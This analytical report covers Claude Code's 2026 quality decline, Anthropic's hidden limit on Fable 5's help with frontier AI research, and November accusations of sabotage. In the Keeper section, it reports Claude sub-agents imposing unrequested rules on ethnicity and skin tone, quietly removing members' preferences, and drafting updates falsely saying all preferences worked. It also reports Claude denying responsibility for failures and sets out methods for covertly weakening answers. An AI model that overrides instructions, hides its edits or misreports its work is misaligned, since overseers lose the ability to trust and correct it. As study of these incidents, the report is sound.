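| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
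|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible changes of mind per 1,000 tool uses | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool uses | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Reading before editing matters because a change to one file can break code in another. The logs also record what Claude did, so they are better evidence than anyone's memory of how it used to behave.

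But the comparison has weaknesses. Claude wrote the analysis, and it had accidentally deleted the January logs, which held most of the work that the team was happy with. Judging from the percentages in the table, the first period contains only about 1,200 edits, while the last contains nearly 15,000. The number of files read per edit was already unstable in the first period, at 21.8 in one week and 5.2 two weeks later. The team also began running more sessions at once, with one to three on two parts of a project in February and ten or more across ten projects in early March. More sessions with less supervision could lead to more interruptions even if the model hadn't changed.

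A script that detected Claude trying to stop early or deny responsibility for a failure went off 173 times between 8 and 25 March and never before then. The team wrote the script in response to that behaviour, so the earlier count of zero is hard to interpret.

A bigger problem for Anthropic's explanation is that most of the fall in files read per edit came before the company lowered the default effort. Claude was reading only 2.8 files per edit in the week of 16 February and 2.5 in the week of 2 March. None of the three changes in the post-mortem can have caused that earlier fall.

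### What Anthropic said before the post-mortem

Vanik's analysis had blamed a setting, introduced gradually in early March, that removed the model's reasoning from the logs. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny that the setting only hid the reasoning, and that Claude might have mistaken the gaps in the logs for a lack of reasoning. That is a fair objection to part of the analysis, but the counts of files read and edits made don't depend on visible reasoning.

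Cherny named a change that fits the February decline better. Since 9 February, Opus 4.6 had used "adaptive thinking", in which the model determines how long it reasons. He said this tended to work better than a fixed reasoning budget, and told users who wanted more reasoning to raise the effort setting.

About five hours later, Cherny had read five transcripts from another user, who had been on high effort throughout rather than the lower default. He reported that Claude hadn't reasoned at all on the turns where it made things up, including a version number and a list of software packages, but had been right when it reasoned deeply. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning. He said his team was investigating and explained how to turn the feature off. The user tried this and still got poor answers, while someone else in the discussion said it made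 a huge difference.

The post-mortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking. It may have been harmless, but Anthropic didn't say so. Together, this omission and the February figures are the best reason to doubt that the three changes explain everything. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) describes users who felt "gaslit" because the company had first implied that nothing was wrong and that they were mostly at fault.

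### What lower effort saves on a flat fee

People who use Claude through the API pay for every token. Most individual users of Claude Code pay a fixed monthly price, $20 for Pro and $100 or $200 for Max, for a limited amount of use. Under these plans, each token the model doesn't write saves Anthropic computing time without reducing its subscription income.

This example uses invented token counts to illustrate how large the saving can be. In November 2026 Anthropic (2026) listed Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. Reasoning counts as output. Suppose medium effort halves the reasoning on a typical request and changes nothing else.

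| Part of one request | Tokens | Cost at high effort | Cost at medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier conversation, from the cache | 100,000 | 2.0 cents | 2.0 cents |
| New input | 2,000 | 1.6 cents | 1.6 cents |
| Visible answer | 500 | 2.0 cents | 2.0 cents |
| Reasoning | 1,500 or 750 | 6.0 cents | 3.0 cents |
| Total | | 11.6 cents | 8.6 cents |

At list price, a developer's 6,000 such requests a month would come to $696 at high effort and $516 at medium. An API customer would save $180. A Max subscriber would pay $200 either way, so Anthropic would get the saving, which would be less than $180 if the list price includes a profit.

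The result is different for subscribers who regularly reach their limit. If Anthropic measures the allowance by cost, medium effort lets them make about 35% more requests for the same fee, and Anthropic saves nothing. This supports the company's statement that medium effort helped users get the most from their limits.

The example's 26% saving is realistic for routine work. *Low-effort-first reasoning* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) tested Sonnet 4.6 on 17 short tasks for Workloft, a small software company. Medium effort cost 30% less than high effort, and the model passed 16 of the 17 tasks at each level.

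Heavy users give Anthropic a much stronger reason to economise. Vanik estimates that the team paid $400 in subscriptions for use in March that would have cost $42,121 at pay-per-token prices. The estimate assumes a price of $75 per million output tokens, nearly twice what Fable 5.2 costs now, but even a quarter of that total would be more than 25 times what the team paid.

Lower effort can also lead to more requests, because a model that edits without reading makes mistakes that then need correcting. Vanik argues that Anthropic therefore spent more on the team than full reasoning would have cost. The team's requests rose 80-fold between February and March, but the team was deliberately expanding its work at the time, and Vanik only guesses how much of the increase came from Claude's mistakes.

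### Delay or cost

Anthropic told Axios that the lower default had nothing to do with a shortage of computing power or with Mythos, a more powerful model it was testing. It said it wanted to reduce delays, and it had received real complaints about them. That motive is hard to separate from saving computing power, because all three changes described in the post-mortem would have reduced the number of tokens that Anthropic's computers had to process or write if they had worked as planned.

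Cost was a consideration. Cherny called medium effort "a sweet spot on the intelligence-latency/cost curve", and Anthropic listed heavy token use among the problems with high effort. The company was also short of capacity. It told Nolan that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours, when it had begun to limit use. In April it tested removing Claude Code from the Pro plan for about 2% of new sign-ups.

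The order in which Anthropic restored high effort fits a cost motive too. API and cloud customers, who pay for each token, got it back on 7 April. So did Enterprise customers, and Anthropic had recently moved large enterprises to usage-based prices. Individual subscribers, who cost Anthropic more when they use more, waited another 15 days. Team customers fit the pattern less neatly, because they also got it back on 7 April but Anthropic's notes call them subscribers. Anthropic could also reply that lower effort made usage allowances last longer, which helped people with small allowances most.

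Anthropic announced the change and let users undo it with one command, which is evidence against the idea that it was trying to save money without anyone noticing. The caching bug also probably made sessions more expensive to run, because at Fable 5.2's prices, 100,000 tokens of conversation cost 2 cents to read from the cache and 80 cents to process as new input.

Vanik's team also looked for signs that Claude reasoned less when Anthropic's servers were busy. After 8 March, Claude's estimated reasoning was about 18% shorter outside American working hours than during them, the opposite of what rationing during the working day would produce. The team still concluded that Anthropic was rationing, because the estimates were especially low in some evening hours, but this evidence is weak. The team named 5 p.m. Pacific time as the worst hour, although its own figures are lower for 7 p.m., and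 the estimate for one of the best hours is based on 13 samples.

Lower cost was probably one reason Anthropic chose medium effort, but no public evidence shows that a shortage of computing power prompted the decision. Anthropic's assurance in the post-mortem that "we never intentionally degrade our models" is true only in the narrow sense that it did not change the model itself. It knowingly gave most users slightly less intelligent answers in exchange for speed.

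### The bugs of August and September 2025

Anthropic had published a similar post-mortem seven months earlier, about three faults in the systems that run its models. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for conversations of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers greatly increased that share, which peaked two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the error affected some people far more than others. Amazon's cloud service, which sells access to the same model, never misrouted more than 0.18% of requests.

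The other two faults began on 25 August. In one, a wrong setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, which produced the stray foreign characters. In the other, new code for choosing each token exposed an error in a compiler (a program that translates code for a particular chip), and the system occasionally discarded the most likely token. Anthropic had fixed or rolled back all three faults on its own services by 16 September.

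Anthropic's statement that demand did not cause these problems is believable, because none of the faults is an obvious way to save money. Efficiency did play an indirect part, since the compiler error affected a shortcut Anthropic used for speed. The company replaced it with a slightly less efficient exact method. Unlike the 2025 faults, which were all accidents and reached API customers, the lower effort and length limits of 2026 were deliberate and did not affect the API.

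In both years, Anthropic's tests missed problems that users had noticed. After the 2025 bugs, it promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on the systems that customers use. Those checks may have worked as intended in spring 2026, since the model and the API were sound, but they would have missed faults in Claude Code, where many developers use the model.

### What Anthropic promised and what followed

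In April 2026 Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code. It said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. Any change that might reduce intelligence would get a longer trial and a gradual release. Anthropic also opened an account on X to explain product decisions, but it did not promise to announce every change in advance. On 23 April it reset all subscribers' usage limits. The reset made up for some of the allowance the caching bug had wasted, but not for the time people had spent correcting Claude's work.

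Anthropic kept effort high when it released Opus 4.8 in late May, making "high" the default and offering a still higher level for the hardest tasks (Anthropic, 2026).

No one has published how many customers left. Nolan reports that several users said they had cancelled, but Anthropic doesn't disclose how many subscribers it has. Its annualised revenue had more than tripled since the end of 2025, to $30 billion, and growth that fast could hide many cancellations. Evidence of the decline in quality is also limited. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had recorded a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and unfinished tasks. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, but these don't show a decline. Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1.

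Subscribers' suspicions returned in October 2026, this time over usage limits. *Claude偷砍额度被抓包！AI会员正在集体变成鬼秤* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, describes a test in which the research firm SemiAnalysis ran the same kind of coding work through two $200 Max accounts on the same day. One account allowed 19% more tokens than the other in each five-hour window, but 20% fewer over the week. At pay-per-token prices, their monthly allowances were worth $11,726 and $9,385. SemiAnalysis concluded that Anthropic was running an unannounced A/B test. The results show that customers paying the same price got different amounts, but two accounts can't show how many people were affected or whether Anthropic assigned the limits at random.

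## Claude Fable 5's hidden limit on AI research in June 2026

In its April post-mortem on Claude Code, Anthropic told customers that it never intentionally degraded its models. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which was designed to give weaker help with certain requests without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, a document that reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. AI researchers protested, and within about two days Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the limit visible.

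### What the system card disclosed

Fable 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had offered to the general public. The same model with fewer safeguards, called Claude Mythos 5, went only to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic said in its launch post that classifiers would check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training one model on another's answers). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer it and the user would see a notice. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

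The 319-page system card added a fourth subject that the launch post left out. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage. Anthropic would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Its examples were systems for initial training, infrastructure for training across many computers, and AI chip design. The limit would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would keep answering rather than hand the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

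The card said that under the hidden limit, the answer would come from Fable 5 itself, altered to be less useful, and it ruled out a switch to a weaker model. Some press accounts, including *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), nevertheless describe the limit as a secret switch of that kind.

The launch post was also misleading about the people affected. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback. The hidden limit did not involve a fallback, so this claim could cover sessions that the limit had weakened.

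Anthropic didn't say how much traffic the affected organisations sent, so the 0.03% figure doesn't show what share of their requests would get weaker help. If they were of average size and sent 0.1% of all traffic, the share would be about 30% (0.03 ÷ 0.1). If they were heavy users who sent 3% of all traffic, it would be 1%.

The limit came with a new model, so existing customers lost nothing and could still use Opus 4.8 as before. It also wasn't a silent update by Abraham and Bucknall's definition, because Anthropic had published it in a dated document about a named model. But Anthropic told the public in the card only that some answers would be weaker, and users had no way to tell whether a particular answer was one of them.

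### Three ways to weaken an answer

Anthropic named three possible methods but did not say which it used. The simplest is prompt modification, in which software changes the request before the model reads it, for example by adding an instruction to keep the answer general. The user sees only the original request and the reply.

A steering vector changes the model's internal calculations. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can record the average activations for two groups of texts, such as detailed and vague technical answers, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction that roughly corresponds to the difference between the groups. The provider can then push the model in that direction while it writes:

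new activations = old activations + strength × steering vector

The push doesn't change the model's weights, and the provider can limit it to flagged requests. A stronger push has a larger effect but is more likely to disrupt the model's reasoning about the rest of the request.

The third method, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, trains a small set of weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In a common version, the provider adds the product of two thin tables of numbers to one of the model's large tables. If the large table is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin tables of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096 contain 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. Companies normally use such additions to make a model better at a particular job, but the same method can also make it worse at one. The provider can load the addition when a classifier flags a request and leave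 it out otherwise.

Altering a model as it runs can do more damage than intended. In its system card, revised on 11 June, Anthropic (2026) reports that early prototypes of the limit caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5. The launched version did not increase apparent distress, but Anthropic did not publish measurements of how much it weakened the model's answers.

Outsiders would have struggled to measure this, because they had no answers from an unrestricted version to compare with. Only Anthropic and a few partners had Mythos 5.

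### Why Anthropic wanted a limit

Anthropic's main argument was that recent models could speed up the creation of their successors. It worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It had raised the same concern in a risk report in February, four months before the launch, so it did not invent the reason to defend Fable 5. It also admitted it was uncertain how severe the risk was.

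The second argument was about enforcement. A limit that acts on the request itself works no matter who sends it. Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use Claude to build competing AI systems, and the company told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such bans are standard in the industry. A ban like this works against a company that signs up under its own name and wants to keep its account, but does little against one that uses false names. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities.

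After the protests began, Anthropic added national security as a reason. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States and its allies have an advantage in AI chips and the software that runs them, and that the company didn't want adversaries using Claude to improve their own chips. This explains why chip design was on the list, but not why the limit also covered American universities and start-ups.

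The first argument assumes that Fable 5 would speed up a rival much more than the models already on sale do. Anthropic's tests give mixed evidence for this. In one test, models try to speed up the training of a small language model. Mythos 5 made it 70 times as fast on average and Opus 4.8 made it 33 times as fast, so a developer who had to use Opus 4.8 would lose about half the speed-up. But Opus 4.7, released in April, reached 51 times. Anthropic also wrote that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing its senior researchers, and that the company saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. A smaller boost could still matter in a close race, but these results don't suggest that access to Fable 5 would by itself let a careless developer catch up.

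### The case for hiding it

Anthropic explained the secrecy in a statement on X, which *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said an invisible safeguard can target requests more narrowly, which let Anthropic release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

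The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Suppose a request contains 20 phrases and one of them triggers the classifier. Someone who sees a notice after each flag can find the trigger within five attempts by repeatedly halving the set of phrases that might contain it. Without a notice, they have to judge from the quality of the answers whether the limit was active, and a moderate change in quality can take hundreds of prompts to detect. A company that shows notices therefore has to block a wider range of wordings, including many that honest people use.

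But Anthropic showed notices for cybersecurity and biology, where successful evasion could do more immediate harm, and it had taken the time to make those classifiers robust. It could have done the same for AI research and released the model later, or released it without this limit at first. By keeping the limit secret, Anthropic avoided both the delay and the gap in protection, but left users unable to tell what they were getting.

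The secrecy might also have worked less well against large laboratories than against individuals. A laboratory developing a frontier model can afford to run thousands of test prompts and measure whether the resulting code trains a model faster. It wouldn't know how good an unrestricted answer would have been, but it could see when another company's model did better and switch to it. A student or a small start-up would be more likely to accept the weaker answer.

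### What the critics objected to

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the criticism came both from supporters of open models and from AI safety researchers who usually agree with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who develops and studies open models, wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that he could not trust the best model in the world to work in his own field. In the post, *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned AI".

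This objection applies even if Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% was right. Language models make mistakes anyway, so once a hidden limit becomes public, anyone who gets a poor answer about machine learning has to wonder whether the model was incapable or the company had intervened. Latent Space's *Open Models, Model Labs vs Agent Labs, and What's Untrainable* (2026) includes several such suspicions. One user claimed that Claude had cut the amount of text a local model could handle to 256 tokens, and another that it had replaced measured data with numbers of its own. Ordinary errors could explain both, and neither user could check. A researcher who tested Fable 5's skill at machine learning would have had the same problem, because the score might be for the limited version.

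Anthropic had treated hidden underperformance as a danger. In the system card, it assessed the risk that a fault in the model's goals might lead it to undermine research at other AI companies. Anthropic considered this unlikely, partly because it thought people at those companies would probably notice clumsy or inexplicable actions. The hidden limit was a mild, deliberate form of behaviour that Anthropic would have treated as a serious failure if the model had started it.

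Anthropic described reducing the model's effectiveness, and no one has shown that it told Fable 5 to insert errors into anyone's work. Many critics called this "sabotage", which goes further than the evidence. The difference matters morally, but it may not matter much to a developer who mistakes a weakened answer for the model's best and builds on it.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic kept full use of the model for itself. He proposed instead that the company with the best model should not use it for frontier AI research, and that everyone else should have access to it. He thought this would stop the frontier from advancing, but it probably wouldn't, because a rival could use the best model to overtake Anthropic, and the next leader would then have to stop. His rule would spread power more evenly, but it would also help the developers Anthropic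 considers careless.

Howard identified a gap in Anthropic's argument. The company wrote that it was concerned about the overall pace of AI development, yet it had used Mythos 5 extensively in its daily work before the release. If faster progress is dangerous in itself, Anthropic's progress is dangerous too. Its position makes sense only if its safeguards are better than other developers', and Anthropic made that judgment itself and benefited from it.

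Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, worried about research in other fields. He imagined the model telling someone working on Alzheimer's disease that it was "becoming a bit dumb when it comes to the AI part". The hidden limit, as described, applied to work on language models and not to medical research, but the boundary between them is unclear. In its launch post, Anthropic described Mythos 5 designing and training a new machine learning model to identify cell types across 138 species. An outside biologist asking Fable 5 for similar help would be writing training code, and nobody outside Anthropic knew how the classifier would treat that request. The visible biology safeguard would probably have blocked it first, since at launch that safeguard covered almost all of biology.

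Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, raised the objection that may do Anthropic the most lasting harm. He wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Lambert similarly described reasonable safety policies mixed with "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics".

Anthropic's terms give this some support. They forbid building a competing model however careful the competitor is, so enforcing them protects Anthropic's business as well as the public. Earlier that month, the company had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. But a company that only wanted to hold back its rivals would have had little reason to announce the plan. Safety and commercial interest both favor the limit, so the limit alone can't show which motive was behind it. A better test is whether Anthropic would lift the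 limit for a rival with good safeguards. In the launch post, it announced ways for vetted cybersecurity and biology researchers to get fuller access, but it offered nothing similar to AI researchers.

### How often the limit would have been wrong

Anthropic wrote that the invisible limit would produce very few false positives, which are harmless requests flagged by mistake. Even if only a tiny share of all requests were flagged by mistake, those could still make up most of the flags, because the requests the limit was meant to catch are so rare.

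Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 of 10 million requests (0.01%) are attempts to develop a rival frontier model, and that the classifier catches 900 of them (90%). Suppose it also wrongly flags 0.02% of the other 9,999,000 requests, or about 2,000. It then flags about 2,900 requests in total, which is 0.029% of traffic and close to Anthropic's estimate. About 69% of those flags are mistakes, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one in 5,000 innocent requests.

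Other assumptions fit the published figure equally well. In the table's second case, real targets are three times as common and the classifier makes fewer mistakes. In the third, the company uses a visible limit and has to block more widely.

| Illustrative case (10 million requests) | Real targets flagged | Innocent requests flagged | Share of traffic flagged | Flags that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
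| 0.01% are targets, 0.02% of the rest flagged | 900 | 2,000 | 0.03% | 69% |
| 0.03% are targets, 0.003% of the rest flagged | 2,700 | 300 | 0.03% | 10% |
| 0.01% are targets, 0.2% of the rest flagged | 900 | 20,000 | 0.21% | 96% |

The first two cases affect almost the same share of traffic, so outsiders can't tell from Anthropic's 0.03% how many innocent people the limit would have affected. To work that out, they would need to know how many flagged requests Anthropic had checked by hand and how many of those were real targets, but Anthropic published neither number.

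In the third case, which Anthropic was trying to avoid, a visible limit might interrupt ten times as many innocent people. But each of them would know at once and could rephrase the request, use another model or complain. The 2,000 people in the first case might spend days on poor advice. They also couldn't report the mistake, so Anthropic would have lost its easiest way of finding out that the classifier was wrong.

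### The reversal

Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the release, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The company apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". From that week, flagged requests for help with frontier development would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, as flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology already did. On 11 June Anthropic rewrote the passage in the system card and listed the change at the top.

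The limit itself remained. Willison welcomed the notices but thought Anthropic should drop the whole category. Lambert added a note to his article praising the quick change, but wrote that it did not fully restore the trust Anthropic had broken.

Under the new version, the latest Opus model takes over automatically in Anthropic's chat apps, and the user learns which model answered. In the API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason, but developers can choose to have an Opus model answer instead. Anthropic's developer documentation lists "frontier_llm" among the reasons, so a program can count how often that reason appears. A company can use the count to judge whether Fable 5 suits its work, which was impossible under the hidden version.

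The notices had a drawback, as Anthropic had predicted. The company warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The rewritten passage in the card says the limit should not affect the vast majority of AI research, but no longer gives an estimate like the earlier 0.03%.

Visible fallback can also cancel much of a new model's advantage. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its attempts and scored 84.3%, so the safeguards removed about 70% of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8. These tasks trigger the safeguards far more often than ordinary use does. The gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was much smaller on SWE-bench Pro, which tests models on real programming problems. Fable 5 scored 80.0% and Mythos 5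 scored 80.3%.

Independent testers had trouble for the same reason. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Others withheld their private test questions because Anthropic had begun keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. Notices at least let testers identify which answers came from Opus 4.8. Under the original policy, the limit was hidden, so testers who asked about training language models would have published a score without knowing what it measured.

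### What Anthropic changed later

Few people can have used the revised safeguards at first, because US export controls led Anthropic to suspend both models on 12 June. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The new classifier blocked that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

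Anthropic said it deliberately blocks some requests it knows are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". Someone who finds a small gap in the classifier then usually reaches only harmless material. Anthropic had made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It said the Amazon technique had exposed only material within that margin and ambiguous defensive work. Opus 4.8 and models from two other companies found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration.

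On that evidence, the new classifier hindered programmers in order to block help that they, or an attacker, could get from weaker models. Anthropic trained the classifier in close cooperation with the US government while Fable 5 was offline, so the company had a strong reason to accept more false positives to get the model back online.

Five weeks later, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards, which had blocked almost every biology question at launch. Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" on 10 June and got a downgrade, though the same question worked normally the next day. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should flag, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new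 examples.

Fable 5 could now explain lab results and symptoms, help students with biology and support doctors with more of their clinical work. It still redirected questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to an Opus model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers therefore could not yet rely on it.

The size of that cut shows roughly how broad the first version was. If people asked similar questions before and after it, about 85% of the biology fallbacks had been for requests that Anthropic later decided to allow. Anthropic had openly chosen the broad version because it thought the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. People could see each fallback and complain about it, and Anthropic asked them to keep complaining.

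Neither announcement mentions a change to the limit on AI research. Anthropic has not published comparable figures for how often that limit now applies or how many of its flags are mistakes.

### Chinese labs and open-model developers

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes how laboratories there buy access from resellers who spread requests across large networks of fraudulent accounts. During one distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The Next Web reports that resellers on Taobao and Telegram have charged as little as a tenth of the official price.

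Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, told the South China Morning Post that Chinese developers might find it "nearly impossible" to use Fable 5 to speed up their own model development. He made this forecast within three days of the release, and no one has published a measurement of how much the limit slowed any laboratory. Flagged users could still get help from Opus 4.8. The notices made the classifier easier to study, so the reversal probably helped people determined to evade the limit somewhat, as Anthropic had feared.

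The limit also affected Western developers. The research firm SemiAnalysis complained that Fable 5 was degrading its work on running models efficiently on graphics chips. Will Brown, research lead at the AI company Prime Intellect, told Wired that Anthropic seemed to be saying "we don't trust anybody else to do AI research". Neither company resembles the foreign adversaries that Anthropic later said it had in mind, though both work on subjects close to the ones it listed.

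Latent Space mentions one analyst's report that usage was shifting from Anthropic to OpenAI, but gives no figures. The new rule on keeping data for 30 days had upset business customers in the same week, so any shift could have had more than one cause. Several developers concluded that they should be able to change models quickly and should keep testing the answers they get.

The episode was useful publicity for developers of open models, because no provider can weaken a model that a customer has already downloaded. Lambert wrote that Anthropic's actions had given his colleagues "unanimous motivation", and he expected them to help rally American open-model development. Nvidia had released an open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, a week earlier, so this revival had begun before Fable 5.

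More American companies have since followed. On a podcast late in the year, Florian Brand and Lambert discussed a new Amazon model, and Brand said that "everyone in the US seems to be releasing their own models". He also mentioned growing pressure on China, whose companies had supplied many of the best open models. Competition with those companies gives American developers a reason to publish models whatever Anthropic does, so it would be hard to show that any particular release resulted from two days of hidden limits in June.

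## The sabotage accusations against Claude in November 2026

After June, Anthropic told users whenever it handed a request about frontier AI research to another model, but many researchers still didn't trust the company. Between 24 and 28 November, several developers accused Claude of secretly damaging their work, and some thought Anthropic had designed it to do so. The accusations ranged from one with no evidence to one backed by a dated record of what Claude had done inside one company.

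### Two complaints about AI research

Pietro Schirano, who runs MagicPath and once worked for Anthropic on contract, started the dispute on 24 November. He wrote on X that if people use Claude models for research, the models will "try to sabotage the work at every stage". He meant machine learning research, according to Pearl's *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (2026). Schirano had built an add-on called "DoNotSabotage" that sends such work to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini Neon instead. His post drew nearly 3 million views, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026).

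A developer known as Astropulse, who makes the image generator Retro Diffusion, then compared two image models he had trained on his own work, one with Claude's help and the other with Gemini Neon's. He showed the Claude version after 24,000 training steps beside the Gemini version after 4,000, and took the result as proof that Schirano was right.

The comparison is striking but weak evidence, because it involves one project and one model from each assistant. A single bad setting, such as how far each step adjusts the weights, can waste most of a training run. If Gemini worked second and could read Claude's code, it also had the advantage of seeing what had failed.

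Astropulse then had Gemini Neon audit his other projects. He reported that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched" and that one program generated its results 1.6 times faster once he removed Claude's changes. The speed-up is good evidence that Claude had written slow code, but it doesn't show why.

Audits by Google's Gemini became a large part of the case against Claude. Google competes with Anthropic, but no one has shown that Gemini is biased against Claude's code. The bigger problem is that a model asked to look for sabotage in a large project will probably find something that looks like it. To judge how much such a finding means, a developer would also have to give Gemini code by other models and by people, without saying who wrote it, and count how often it reported sabotage.

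AI auditors can also miss actual sabotage. Anthropic once built three models to be saboteurs and tested whether its pre-release checks would catch them. The automated auditor exposed only one. A person found the evidence against the other two by reading a selection of the most suspicious transcripts.

### The missing preferences at Keeper

Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the dating service Keeper, made the most detailed accusation. On 27 and 28 November he posted excerpts from Claude's logs, Slack messages and the history of Keeper's code. Faisal (2026) describes the sequence of events in *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences*.

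On 15 October a Keeper engineer told Claude to test how well the matching system handled every preference members had stated about looks, including skin tone. On 20 October the head of machine learning asked Claude to add both members' ethnicities to the model that predicts attraction, and Claude agreed. An hour later a sub-agent, a copy of Claude working on one part of the job, labelled ethnicity a protected trait and blocked its use unless Keeper's leadership approved. About half an hour later, another sub-agent extended the block to skin tone.

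On 22 October Claude recorded that the restriction would stand unless the head of machine learning objected. It then left skin tone out of a shortened Slack update to the leadership. Later that day it told an engineer that skin-tone preferences should stay, while another sub-agent was removing them. On 19 November it drafted an update for the leadership confirming that all stated preferences were working.

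Antipov (2026) adds in *Наняли программиста, получили цензора. Разработчики обвинили Claude в скрытом саботаже* that Claude Opus 5.5 made the decisive edit on 6 November and that the edit passed review as a bug fix. The filter deleted any written preference that mentioned skin tone, along with everything else in the same entry. When a test member rated light skin and blue eyes as "very important", the filter deleted both preferences. Keeper estimates that this affected about 6.5% of members who had written such preferences, and that the filter also deleted unrelated details in nearly a quarter of those cases.

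Kozloski also accused Claude of sabotaging a model that estimates IQ, but had not published those logs. No outsider has audited his account of the skin-tone filter, although he offered to show independent researchers the material in a live screenshare.

If the excerpts are accurate, Claude overrode its instructions and left the people in charge with false beliefs about their product. Some users on X and Bluesky were more troubled by what Keeper was building. But even someone who thinks a dating service shouldn't filter by skin tone could want Claude to refuse openly so the company could decide what to do next.

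The Keeper case gives little support to the theory that Claude protects Anthropic from competitors, since Keeper is a dating service and doesn't compete with Anthropic. The limits that Anthropic built into Claude Fable 5.2 can't explain the edit either, because Claude made it three days before that model came out.

### Anthropic's reply

Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team answered Schirano on 25 November. He wrote that "we don't degrade answers about AI research at serving time" and added that Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills in training. He posted a longer reply on 27 November. Anthropic had issued no formal statement by 28 November, according to *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026), though Arbus used "we" to refer to the company.

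Arbus wrote that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work". He called June's hidden safeguard a mistake and pointed out that some of the circulating screenshots came from the outdated system card for Fable 5. He thought some of the new reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself" during long tasks. Anthropic had also seen this in models without Fable 5.2's training limits, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's reporting.

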